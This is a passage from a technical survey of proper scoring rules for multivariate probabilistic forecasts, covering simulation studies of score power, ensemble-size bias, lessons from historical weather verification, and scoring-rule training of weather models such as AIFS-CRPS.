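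Hudson tested part of this on small networks that had already learned to steer. Further training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision, which is comparable to training on past data, reduced the steering. Zero-sum training with two differing forecasts reduced it faster and further. The experiment does not show whether a language model trained only on resolved questions would learn to steer. A developer could test for this directly by asking a model the same question twice, telling it once that a mediator will act on the answer and once that nobody will see the answer until the strike is over.

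## Simulation studies of how well each score detects errors

Over an unlimited number of outcomes, a strictly proper score gives the true forecast the best average. But evaluators have a limited number of outcomes, and over 50 strikes or storms a flawed forecast may get a better average than the true one by luck. How often this happens depends on the score, the flaw and the number of outcomes. Researchers have mostly studied this by simulation.

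In these studies, researchers draw outcomes from a distribution they have chosen, so they know the true forecast. They then introduce one error into a copy of it, such as a shifted mean, a different spread or a missing correlation. They score both forecasts on the same outcomes and measure the difference in average score, or how often the flawed forecast scores better. For the dockworkers' strike, they might simulate a thousand strikes in which early starts cost more. One forecast would include this relationship, and the other would have the correct distributions of start dates and losses but treat the two as independent.

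### The energy score and wrong correlations

In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) simulated 1,000 outcomes of two normally distributed quantities and took 1,000 draws from each forecast. They measured the percentage by which an incorrect forecast's average energy score, a penalty, exceeded the true forecast's. Errors in correlation raised the score only slightly. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the forecast's was 0.4, the score rose by less than 2%. In the most extreme case, where the two quantities were always equal but the forecast treated them as independent, it rose by 7.4%. They also proved that the increase in this worst case stays below 15% for any number of quantities.

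Errors in the mean raised the penalty many times over, but the comparison is not fair because some of the means were wrong by more than ten standard deviations.

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) introduced the variogram score in response to this weakness. In *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, they found it "distinctly more discriminative" about correlations than the energy score, both in simulations of 5 or 15 quantities with normal or Poisson distributions and for wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) report that only the variogram score with exponent 0.5 avoided ranking errors throughout the study.

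### Why percentages mislead

The relative change in a score depends on the size of the true forecast's penalty, which doesn't indicate how easily an evaluator can tell two forecasts apart. In the two-by-two table of June starts and large losses, assuming independence worsens the variogram score by 56%, the joint Brier score by 14% and the energy score by 7%. But because the two forecasts have the same marginals, an evaluator needs about 45 strikes with any of the three scores to detect the independent forecast four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

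Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, made this objection to Pinson and Tastu and repeated their simulation with a different measure, the Diebold–Mariano test. The test divides the average difference in score between two forecasts by its standard error, and a result above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. With 512 outcomes and a true correlation of zero, the energy score gave a result of about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideal for normal distributions, did only slightly better, with thresholds of 0.4 and −0.4. The variogram score did slightly worse, with thresholds of 0.6 and −0.5.

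Relative change and test results can rank scores in opposite orders. Ziel and Berk designed a score that multiplies a score for the marginals by one for the copula. In one case with a badly wrong correlation, its relative change was 12%, compared with 5% for the energy score, but the energy score had higher test results across the simulation.

In a second simulation, Ziel and Berk made different errors comparable by adjusting errors in the mean, spread and correlation of two quantities until each worsened the expected log score by 0.35. With 256 outcomes, the average test results ranged from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score and about 3 to 8 for the energy score, so the energy score detected every error. The variogram score did not detect a shift common to both means, as theory predicts.

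Their third simulation used distributions far from normal. In it, someone showers at six, seven or eight each morning, so electricity use has exactly one peak, at an unpredictable hour. One wrong forecast gave each hour the correct distribution but treated the hours as independent, so it sometimes predicted no peak or three peaks. Another was a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. With 32 outcomes, the energy score distinguished all seven wrong forecasts from the true distribution, with average results between about 4 and 14. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed on at least one.

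### Realistic financial forecasts

Alexander and colleagues tested forecasts that were wrong in several ways at once. They fitted eight statistical models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight quantities in each data set. They treated each model in turn as the truth, used it to generate 5,000 possible values for the next day, and scored all eight models on those values. They repeated this every quarter over many years, which gave about 1,600 comparisons per score.

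In these simulations, a wrong model sometimes scored better than the true one on a single outcome. When the true model had changing volatilities and correlations, this happened 31–32% of the time under the variogram score with exponent 0.5, 39–42% under the energy score and the variogram score with exponent 1, and 50–54% under the variogram score with exponent 2. Averaged over all eight choices of true model, the variogram score with exponent 0.5 still had the fewest errors, and the one with exponent 2 had the most.

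The results also support Ziel and Berk's objection to percentages. Exponent 2 had by far the largest relative differences, with wrong models averaging 78 times the true model's penalty, compared with 1.23 times for the energy score. Yet it was the least reliable, and sometimes ranked a wrong model first even after 5,000 outcomes. Exponent 2 squares the differences between quantities, which lets a few extreme outcomes dominate the average. Exponent 0.5 takes the square roots of the differences, which limits the influence of those outcomes.

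Alexander and colleagues prefer the variogram score with exponent 0.5, while Ziel and Berk prefer the energy score. One reason for the disagreement is that Ziel and Berk tested the variogram score only with exponent 1, which also did about as well as the energy score in the financial study. The two studies also tested different forecasts. Most of the financial models were wrong about both the marginals and the dependence, so their results do not show how well each score detects wrong correlations alone. Counting wins also ignores their size, and a score that loses slightly more often can still identify the truth sooner if it wins by larger margins.

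The low percentages that Pinson and Tastu found are therefore a poor reason to reject the energy score. The energy score puts low weight on dependence, but an evaluator can raise that weight by lowering the score's exponent $\beta$. In the two-by-two table, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the weight on dependence from 41% to 68% of the weight on each marginal question. The evaluator can also add a variogram score with exponent 0.5. In 2025, Pic and colleagues concluded from this literature that no single score is best at everything.

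### How many outcomes and scenarios are enough

The most systematic study is by Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They measured each score's power, the probability of detecting a flaw when the risk of a false alarm is 5%, for 19 types of error. They adjusted the size of each error so that the log score had a power of 0.8 with 30 outcomes. The log score is a natural baseline because, by a theorem of Neyman and Pearson, no test separates two known distributions better than one based on their likelihoods.

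The other scores usually did worse. The table gives their power for seven of the errors, averaged over forecasts with different numbers of quantities, each with its most favorable number of scenarios. A value below 0.1 is little better than chance.

| Error in the forecast | Average CRPS of the marginals | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means wrong | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
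| One quantity's spread too small | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Skewness wrong | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correlations missing between all quantities | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlations missing within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| False correlations between all quantities | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| An extra cluster of outcomes | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The energy and variogram scores are about equally poor at detecting missing correlations between all quantities. The variogram score is better than the energy score when the missing correlations are only within pairs. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is best at detecting all three correlation errors, but those tests used normal distributions, which suit it. It fails to detect an extra cluster of outcomes in the forecast.

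Power also depends on the number of quantities and scenarios. For errors in the mean, the CRPS and the energy score matched the log score's power with up to 32 quantities and at least 1,024 scenarios. With fewer scenarios than quantities, their power fell below 0.2, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes instead of 30 to match the log score. For missing correlations, the energy score reached a power of 0.5 only with 16 quantities and at least 8,192 scenarios. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score on this error.

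Larger errors are easier to detect. Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to data from solar power plants, treated it as the truth, and tested forecasts of 9,864 quantities with 100 scenarios and 30 outcomes. Removing all the correlations would have cost a plant operator 2.3% of profit. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, while the CRPS, which depends only on the marginals, did no better than chance. Adding a small constant to every quantity would have cost 5.1% of profit. The CRPS always detected that error, but the energy score had a power of 0.19 and the variogram score 0.05.

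A strike forecast has only a few quantities, so Ziel and Berk's two-quantity simulation is a closer guide. Their test result grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so a result of 4 with 512 outcomes means that about 200 outcomes would be enough to detect the error four times in five when a forecast gives unrelated quantities a correlation of 0.4. A benchmark with 30 strikes could detect only much larger errors.

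The number of scenarios also affects how well a score detects errors. In the electricity example, Ziel and Berk varied it from 16 to 16,384. For three of the wrong forecasts, the energy score stopped improving at about 1,000 scenarios, but for the two subtlest errors even 16,384 may have been too few. The variogram score worked almost as well with 16 or 32 scenarios as with thousands. More scenarios describe the forecast more precisely, but they can't make up for a shortage of outcomes. Marcotte and colleagues recommend increasing both, and note that researchers typically use only 7 evaluation periods from a standard electricity data set with 5,790 time points.

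### The bias from scoring a small ensemble

With few scenarios, the usual formula for the CRPS also favors forecasts that are too narrow. The formula subtracts a spread term, which is the sum of the distances between all pairs of scenarios divided by $2m^2$, where $m$ is the number of scenarios. In $m$ of the $m^2$ pairs, a scenario is paired with itself, at a distance of zero. The spread term is therefore on average only $(m-1)/m$ of its correct size, and the forecaster gets too little credit for expressing uncertainty.

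Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scenarios are independent draws from a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation $s$. The average distance from a scenario to the outcome is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}$, and the average distance between two different scenarios is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$. The expected penalty is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1+s^2} \;-\; \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

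Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives the best-scoring spread:

$$s^* = \frac{r}{\sqrt{2-r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

With 2 scenarios, $r$ is 0.5 and the best spread is 38% of the correct one. The best spread rises to 79% with 8 scenarios and 85% with 12. The energy score with $\beta = 1$ has the same optimum if several quantities are jointly normal and the forecaster narrows the whole distribution proportionally, because both distances then change by the same factors as for one quantity.

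The Brier score has the same problem when an evaluator estimates a probability by counting scenarios. If the forecaster draws scenarios with a strike probability of $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

The last term comes from the randomness of the draws and is smallest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If the true probability is 70%, the best $p$ is 90% with 2 scenarios and 73% with 8.

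Dividing the sum in the CRPS or energy score by $2m(m-1)$ instead of $2m^2$ fixes this, because $r$ becomes 1 and the correct spread scores best. Statisticians call such scores fair. In *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, Leutbecher and Baran (2024) trace the idea to Fricker and coauthors (2013), who assumed that the scenarios were independent and came from the same distribution as the outcome. Ferro (2014) extended it to exchangeable scenarios, whose order carries no information, and dropped the requirement that the forecast match the true distribution.

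Shuffling a list of scenarios removes any information in their order, but a language model that writes them all in one answer can still exploit the fair score by choosing scenarios that complement each other. A developer can prevent this by drawing each scenario independently in a separate rollout. The fair score corrects only for bias, so a score from two scenarios is still much noisier than one from a hundred.

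### The log score and ensemble size

Small ensembles distort the log score in the opposite direction. Leutbecher and Baran study the common practice of fitting a normal distribution to the scenarios and taking its log score. With few scenarios, the fitted distribution is sometimes much too narrow, and the log score penalizes this so heavily that forecasters get better scores by spreading their scenarios too widely. If the $m$ scenarios come from a normal distribution with the correct mean, their formulas imply that the best-scoring spread for $d$ quantities is $\sqrt{(m-1)/(m-d-2)}$ times the correct one.

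| Scenarios | Best spread, usual CRPS or energy score | Best spread, log score, one quantity | Best spread, log score, four quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79% | 118% | 187% |
| 12 | 85% | 111% | 135% |
| 50 | 96% | 102% | 106% |
| 100 | 98% | 101% | 103% |

Even when the $m$ scenarios come from the true distribution of the $d$ quantities, their log score is worse than that distribution's own score, by about $d(d+3)/(4m)$ when $m$ is large. With 100 scenarios, the gap is 0.07 for four quantities and 0.45 for twelve. The gap grows roughly with $d^2$ because the evaluator must estimate a correlation for every pair of quantities from the same scenarios.

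Leutbecher and Baran measured the effect on forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in autumn 2023. For two-day forecasts of temperature at four points about 1,000 kilometers apart, the log score was 9.42 worse with 8 scenarios than with 100. The effect was strong enough to reverse sensible rankings, since a six-day forecast with 100 scenarios scored better than a two-day forecast with 12.

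The fair log score shrinks the term for the outcome's distance from the mean and then subtracts a constant that depends only on $d$ and $m$. This correction reduced the gap from 9.42 to 0.06. The derivation assumes that the scenarios are draws from a joint normal distribution and that there are more than $d + 2$ of them. Several of the weather forecasts were far from normal, but the correction still removed at least 88% of the difference between small and large ensembles in all 13 sets of quantities tested.

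### From simulated errors to real forecasters

The researchers choose the errors in these simulations, so the results do not show which errors language models make or how large they are. A language model might make several errors at once, such as favoring round numbers, underestimating the chance of a long strike and missing the link between date and cost. Alexander and colleagues came closest to testing such mixtures, but their wrong forecasts came from statistical models fitted to market data. Most of the simulations draw each outcome independently. Real strikes can share causes, such as a recession, so 200 of them may provide less information than 200 simulated ones.

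The forecasts in these studies also do not respond to the score. In training, a model changes its forecasts to reduce its penalty, so a score's power to detect an error is only a rough guide to whether the model will correct it. If a score needs 1,000 outcomes to reveal a missing correlation, a model that trains on 50,000 questions may still learn the correlation. The model may instead use its limited capacity to improve the marginals, because doing so reduces the penalty more.

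## What weather services learned from scoring forecasts

Weather services have had to score real forecasts since the 1880s, and they discovered early how easily a score can reward the wrong forecast.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that he forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times, so 96.6% of all his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

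Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle soon proposed other measures. In all of them, higher is better.

| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that were correct | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert: correct tornado forecasts, divided by all cases with a tornado or a forecast of one | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert: the same after subtracting hits expected by chance | 0.216 | 0 |
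| Peirce: share of tornado cases forecast, minus share of quiet cases with a false alarm | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle: squared correlation of forecasts and outcomes | 0.142 | Undefined |

The new measures give no credit for never forecasting a tornado, but they produce widely different ratings of Finley's forecasts. They also reward different behavior. To maximize the share of correct forecasts, a forecaster should announce a tornado only if its probability is above 50%. To maximize Peirce's measure, the forecaster should announce one whenever the probability is above 1.8%, the overall frequency of tornadoes, because one extra hit among 51 tornado cases outweighs 53 extra false alarms among 2,752 quiet ones. So a forecaster who can only say yes or no has to know which measure will be used. Stating a probability avoids this and lets users choose their own thresholds. Nichols, another participant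 in the debate, observed in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low for an ordinary forecast.

### Hedging and skill scores

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used the terms "hedging" and "playing the system" for letting the score decide the forecast, and noted that it is often easier to analyze how a forecast will affect the score than to analyze the weather. Brier intended his squared-error score to remove this temptation. When the US Weather Bureau tried it on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods, some staff objected. Brier attributed this partly to their disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained in only half of the cases where they had put the probability of rain at 80% or more.

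In 1967 Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein examined hedging in probability forecasts, meaning any difference between what forecasters believe and what they report. Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, quotes two maxims from their paper: meteorologists should state their true beliefs, and meteorologists who are scored can be expected to hedge to get the best score. The two are compatible only if the score is proper.

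Propriety is easy to lose again when someone tries to make the score more readable. Because a Brier score depends heavily on how common the event is, meteorologists compare it with the score of a reference forecast, usually climatology, which gives the long-run frequency every time:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that only match the reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the skill score is proper if $B_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant taken from other data. But evaluators often compute it from the same outcomes they use to score the forecasts. Each occurrence of a rare event then raises the divisor and reduces the penalty for misses, which rewards forecasts that are too low. Murphy showed in 1973 that the resulting hedging is generally modest and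 that the score is approximately proper with 100 or more forecasts.

Calculating skill for each forecast separately and averaging the results is much worse. If climatology is 10%, the Brier penalty for forecasting climatology is 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it does not. Dividing by these numbers makes an error count 81 times as much on a day without the event as on a day with it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% then gets the best expected skill by forecasting 0.5%.

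Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a wide class of scores cannot be both proper and equitable. An equitable score gives every constant forecast the same expected score. If an event happens 10% of the time, a score that rewards honesty normally has to favor always forecasting 10% over always forecasting 90%. That can seem unfair, since neither takes more skill. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) reports exceptions, but they are not strictly proper. For example, a score could give a penalty of 0.9 for a miss if the forecast was below 10%, and 0.1 for a false alarm if it was 10% or more. With a base rate of 10%, every constant forecast has an expected penalty of 0.09, and forecasters never do worse in expectation by reporting their true probability, but forecasts of 11% and 99% always receive the same penalty.

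### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate the habit of examining forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards forecasters who always predict one.

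They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that were only partly predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part, the "unconditional" one knows only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" also knows the predictable part but always forecasts 2.5 standard deviations too high.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
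| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist does best on the extreme cases even though it is by far the worst overall. In further simulations, this problem disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster could then predict the extremes.

Scoring only extreme cases is a special case of multiplying a proper score $S$ by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If the forecaster believes $Q$, with density $q$, the expected penalty for reporting $P$ is

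$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[w(Y)\,S(P,Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q[w(Y)]\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_w}\big[S(P,Y)\big], \qquad q_w(y) = \frac{w(y)\,q(y)}{\mathbb{E}_Q[w(Y)]}.$$

The report does not affect the first factor. The second is the expected score in a world where outcomes follow $Q_w$, so the best report is $Q_w$ instead of $Q$. For a yes-or-no event with probability $q$ and weight $w$ on "yes", this becomes

$$p^* = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

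An event with a 10% chance and a weight of five therefore draws a report of 0.5/1.4, or about 36%.

In a joint forecast, the distortion spreads to correlated outcomes. In the two-by-two table of strikes, a June start and a large loss each have a probability of 50% and usually occur together. If the evaluator doubles the weight of cases with large losses, the best report for a large loss rises to 67%. The best report for a June start also rises, to 60%, although the weights don't depend on the start date. Selecting questions by their outcome has the same effect as weighting them. A developer who balances the training data by keeping every question that ended in "yes" but only one in five that ended in "no" gives "yes" five times the weight of "no".

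Weights are safe if they depend only on what was known in advance. An evaluator can weight strike forecasts for large ports five times as heavily as those for small ports, provided the same weights apply when no strike happens.

An evaluator who cares about extreme losses can instead put the weights on the thresholds of the CRPS:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int w(x)\,\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

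Each threshold's Brier score has the same weight whatever the outcome, so the score remains proper. Suppose only thresholds above 3 billion dollars count, and a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a loss of 5 billion and otherwise expects 1 billion. The honest forecast has a penalty of 0.08 if the loss is small and 1.28 if it is large, or 0.32 on average. Predicting 5 billion with certainty has a penalty of 2 if the loss is small and 0 if it is large, or 1.6 on average. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again ranked last under this kind of weighting.

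Allen and colleagues show that, for an ensemble, the evaluator can simply replace every scenario or outcome below 3 billion with 3 billion and compute the ordinary CRPS. They extend the idea to the energy and variogram scores, so that an evaluator can emphasize combinations such as several days of moderate rain that together cause a flood. However, the score ignores differences between forecasts below the threshold. In tests by Lerch and colleagues, the weights generally did not help to detect wrong forecasts, and the ordinary log score was often at least as powerful. The weights are instead useful for expressing which outcomes matter to the user.

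### Near misses and the double penalty

Suppose a forecast map shows a storm with the right shape and strength but 50 kilometers too far east. An evaluator who compares the map with the observations point by point finds one error where the storm was and another where the forecast put it. A map with no storm has only the first error, so it scores better. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and Pic and colleagues note that it can affect forecasts in space and time together. The double penalty also favors blurred maps, which can have a lower squared error while looking less like real weather, as *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) points out.

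Some blurring is right in a probability forecast. A forecaster who does not know where a storm will go should give many places a moderate probability. But a forecast of one compact storm differs from a forecast of scattered showers in the dependence between places, which a point-by-point score does not measure.

The oldest remedy is to widen the target. In 1887 a meteorologist named Curtis rescored a later set of Finley's forecasts, counting neighboring districts as well, and Gilbert's first ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.40. The modern version is the Fractions Skill Score, or FSS. For each point, the evaluator calculates the fraction of the surrounding neighborhood in which rain exceeds some threshold, once for the forecast ($f$) and once for the observations ($o$), and computes

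$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (f-o)^2}{\sum f^2 + \sum o^2}.$$

The same formula works for errors in timing. If a one-week strike happens a week later than forecast, the FSS is 0 with a neighborhood of one week, 0.67 with three weeks and 0.8 with five. The way the score rises as the neighborhood widens shows roughly how far off the forecast was.

Evaluators often call a forecast skillful once its fractions skill score (FSS) passes $(1+\bar o)/2$, where $\bar o$ is the observed frequency of the event. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) argues that forecasts below this threshold can still have considerable skill, and proposes random forecasts as the baseline. Meteorologists designed the FSS for yes-or-no maps. *The fractions skill score for ensemble forecast verification* compares four ways to compute it for ensembles and finds that only one behaves well as the number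 of scenarios changes.

A more basic problem for training is that the forecast appears in the denominator of the FSS. Suppose an event at a single place has a true probability $q$ each day, and a forecaster always gives it probability $p$. Over many days the FSS approaches $2pq/(p^2+q)$, which is highest at $p = \sqrt{q}$. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting 32% for a 10% event, so the FSS is not proper for probabilities.

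Pooling over a neighborhood does not by itself make a score improper. The share of a neighborhood that gets heavy rain is a feature of the outcome, like the features that Pic and colleagues use to build scores, so applying a proper score to the forecast of that share gives a proper score for the full forecast. Stein and Stoop have proposed neighborhood versions of the CRPS and the Brier score. Such scores do not measure errors smaller than the neighborhood, so someone has to choose its size in advance.

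Object-based methods compare whole storms. The evaluator outlines each storm in the forecast and in the observations, then reports separate errors for location, size and intensity. One well-known method, SAL, is named for structure, amplitude and location. H. H. Clayton made a similar request in 1891, asking that the time, duration and intensity of weather be judged separately before anyone combined them. These methods are good diagnostics but risky as rewards, because the evaluator must first match each forecast storm to a real one. Only matched storms have a location error, so a forecaster can avoid it by leaving out doubtful storms, unless a separate penalty covers misses and false alarms.

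A model puts all its probability on a strike that starts on June 17 and costs 2 billion dollars. The strike costs that much but starts on June 10. On a grid with weekly bands, the joint Brier score is 2, the worst possible, and a forecast of August and 10 billion would have scored the same. Separate CRPS values are 7 days for the date and zero for the loss. Both CRPS scores are proper, and together they measure the error exactly.

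A score can also ignore timing errors of up to a week by shifting the forecast in either direction until it fits best. This is useful as a diagnostic because it distinguishes a forecast that is only a week late from one that is wrong in every way, but using it as a reward encourages overconfidence. For example, if a forecaster thinks June 3, June 10 and June 17 are equally likely, the honest forecast gives each date a probability of one third. Under the ordinary CRPS, that forecast has an expected penalty of 3.1 days, compared with 4.7 for naming June 10 with certainty. With shifting, the honest forecast still has an expected penalty of 1.6 days because it is spread out, while the June 10 forecast has none because it can always be moved to the correct date.

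### Making a score readable

A skill score says how much better a forecast is than the reference, but not why. In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that the forecaster said $p_k$ on $n_k$ of $N$ occasions and the event followed with frequency $\bar o_k$. With $\bar o$ for the overall frequency,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

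The reliability term measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score of the reference forecast, which is always the overall frequency. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same numbers by scoring three sets of forecasts: the originals, the originals with each $p_k$ replaced by $\bar o_k$, and the reference. Reliability is how much the score improves from the first set to the second, and resolution is how much better the second set scores than the third.

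Finley's forecasts, read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, have a Brier score of 0.0339. This splits into 0.0186 for reliability, minus 0.0025 for resolution, plus 0.0179 for uncertainty. Finley did worse than climatology entirely because of poor calibration. Tornadoes followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the others. Had Finley stated those two probabilities, the score would have been 0.0153, which is 14% better than climatology. That 14% is the same number as Doolittle's 0.142.

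The parts of the Brier score make poor rewards on their own. Resolution depends only on how the forecaster groups the cases, so someone who says 0% before every tornado and 100% before every day without one has perfect resolution. Splitting the score also requires many forecasts per group. If every stated probability is different, each group holds one case, and the whole Brier score counts as poor reliability.

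Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended the split to proper scores in general, including those for joint forecasts. With any of these scores, how good a forecast looks depends on the reference it is compared with. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature that had a CRPS of 0.138°C, about 0.08°C better than climatology's 0.22°C. Their advantage was only about half as large over a simple forecast based on the previous summer, which picks up some of the warming trend and had a CRPS of 0.18°C.

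Rank histograms check the calibration of an ensemble. For each case, the evaluator ranks the outcome by counting how many scenarios lie below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, every rank is equally common over many cases, and the histogram is flat. Pic and colleagues describe how to interpret other shapes. A slope means the forecasts are biased. A U shape means outcomes fall at the edges too often because the scenarios are too close together, and a hump in the middle means the scenarios are too spread out.

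Scenarios that cover several quantities have no natural order, so the evaluator first needs a rule that turns each one into a single number. The rule determines which errors the histogram can reveal. Suppose early strikes cost more, but a model treats date and loss as independent. Separate histograms for date and loss can both be flat despite this error. To detect it, the evaluator can rank the scenarios and the outcome together by date and again by loss, then add each one's two ranks. Real strikes tend to be early and expensive or late and cheap, so their sums lie near the middle, while the model's scenarios include many very low and very high sums. The outcome's sum therefore usually ranks near the middle of the scenarios' sums, which gives the histogram a hump. A flat histogram is weaker evidence about the model than a hump, because opposite errors in different cases can cancel.

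In 1893 the meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any one number could express the worth of a forecast, and described the detailed tables of forecasts and outcomes that the German weather service had kept since 1886. Modern practice is similar. Scheuerer and Hamill "strongly recommend" considering several scores before drawing conclusions. A developer could apply this by choosing one proper score in advance to rank or train models, and using other scores, histograms and displacement errors to find out what went wrong. Choosing the main score after seeing the results would let the developer pick whichever favors the preferred model.

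### Where language model questions differ

A weather service can forecast rain at thousands of places every day and check the forecasts the next day. But dockworkers at a given port may strike only once in many years, so an evaluator of language models has to pool questions about strikes, elections and share prices, which have no common climatology.

Pooling questions with different base rates can make a model look skilled when it forecasts only those base rates. Suppose half of the questions concern events that happen 90% of the time and the other half events that happen 10% of the time. The overall frequency is 50%, so the pooled reference forecast has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that forecasts each group's base rate scores 0.09, an apparent skill of 64%. Hamill and Juras (2006) warned that the Brier skill score can misstate skill in this way even for weather forecasts, because climatology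 varies from place to place.

Question wording also affects resolution. If a model says 90% for each of 100 questions of the form "will the strike be avoided?", and 90 of the strikes are avoided, its Brier score is 0.09 and its resolution is zero. If half the questions are reworded as "will there be a strike?" and the model says 10% for those, the Brier score is still 0.09, but the resolution rises to 0.16. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, encountered this problem in a four-year geopolitical contest with hundreds of varied questions. They propose averaging the decomposition over the possible ways of labeling the answers, which removes the effect of wording but cannot supply a meaningful base rate.

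Calibration checks carry over better because a rank has no units, so one histogram can combine questions measured in days and in dollars. With 30 questions, though, the histogram can have only a few broad bars. To measure skill, the evaluator can choose a reference forecast for each question, such as the share of past contract talks that ended in a strike, and subtract the reference's penalty from the model's. The resulting score is still proper if the evaluator fixes the reference beforehand.

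An evaluator can test how well a model forecasts the dependence between two quantities without an outside reference. Given a hundred scenarios for a strike's date and cost, the evaluator can shuffle the costs among the scenarios that include a strike and score the list again. The shuffled list has the same dates and the same costs, so over many questions any advantage of the original comes from how the model paired them. This comparison should be used only as a diagnostic, because a model trained on the difference in scores could increase it by making the shuffled list worse.

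## Weather models trained on scoring rules

Weather models offer the best evidence on whether training on a score corrects the errors that the score can detect. Several groups now train large neural networks with a scoring rule as the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The network produces a small ensemble of forecasts for a past date, the developers' code scores the ensemble against the weather that followed, and training adjusts the network to lower the loss. Each forecast covers millions of related quantities, so these models also show what happens to the dependence between quantities when the loss ignores it.

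### AIFS-CRPS and the "almost fair" score

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make one ensemble member, the network takes the recent state of the atmosphere and some random noise and calculates the weather six hours later. Feeding the result back in extends the forecast to 15 days. To save computing power, the developers trained it with only two or four members per case. With two members, the usual CRPS would favor a spread only 38% as wide as the correct one, so they turned to the fair version. For members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outcome $y$, it is

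$$\text{fair CRPS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y| - |x_1 - x_2|\big).$$

The penalty is zero if the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. If one member matches the outcome exactly, the penalty is zero wherever the other member lies, so training does not correct a second member that is 50 degrees too warm. Exact matches would be rare with precise numbers, but developers often train networks with 16-bit numbers, whose coarse rounding makes matches more likely.

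Lang and colleagues therefore mixed the two versions:

$$\text{almost fair CRPS} = 0.95 \times \text{fair CRPS} + 0.05 \times \text{usual CRPS}.$$

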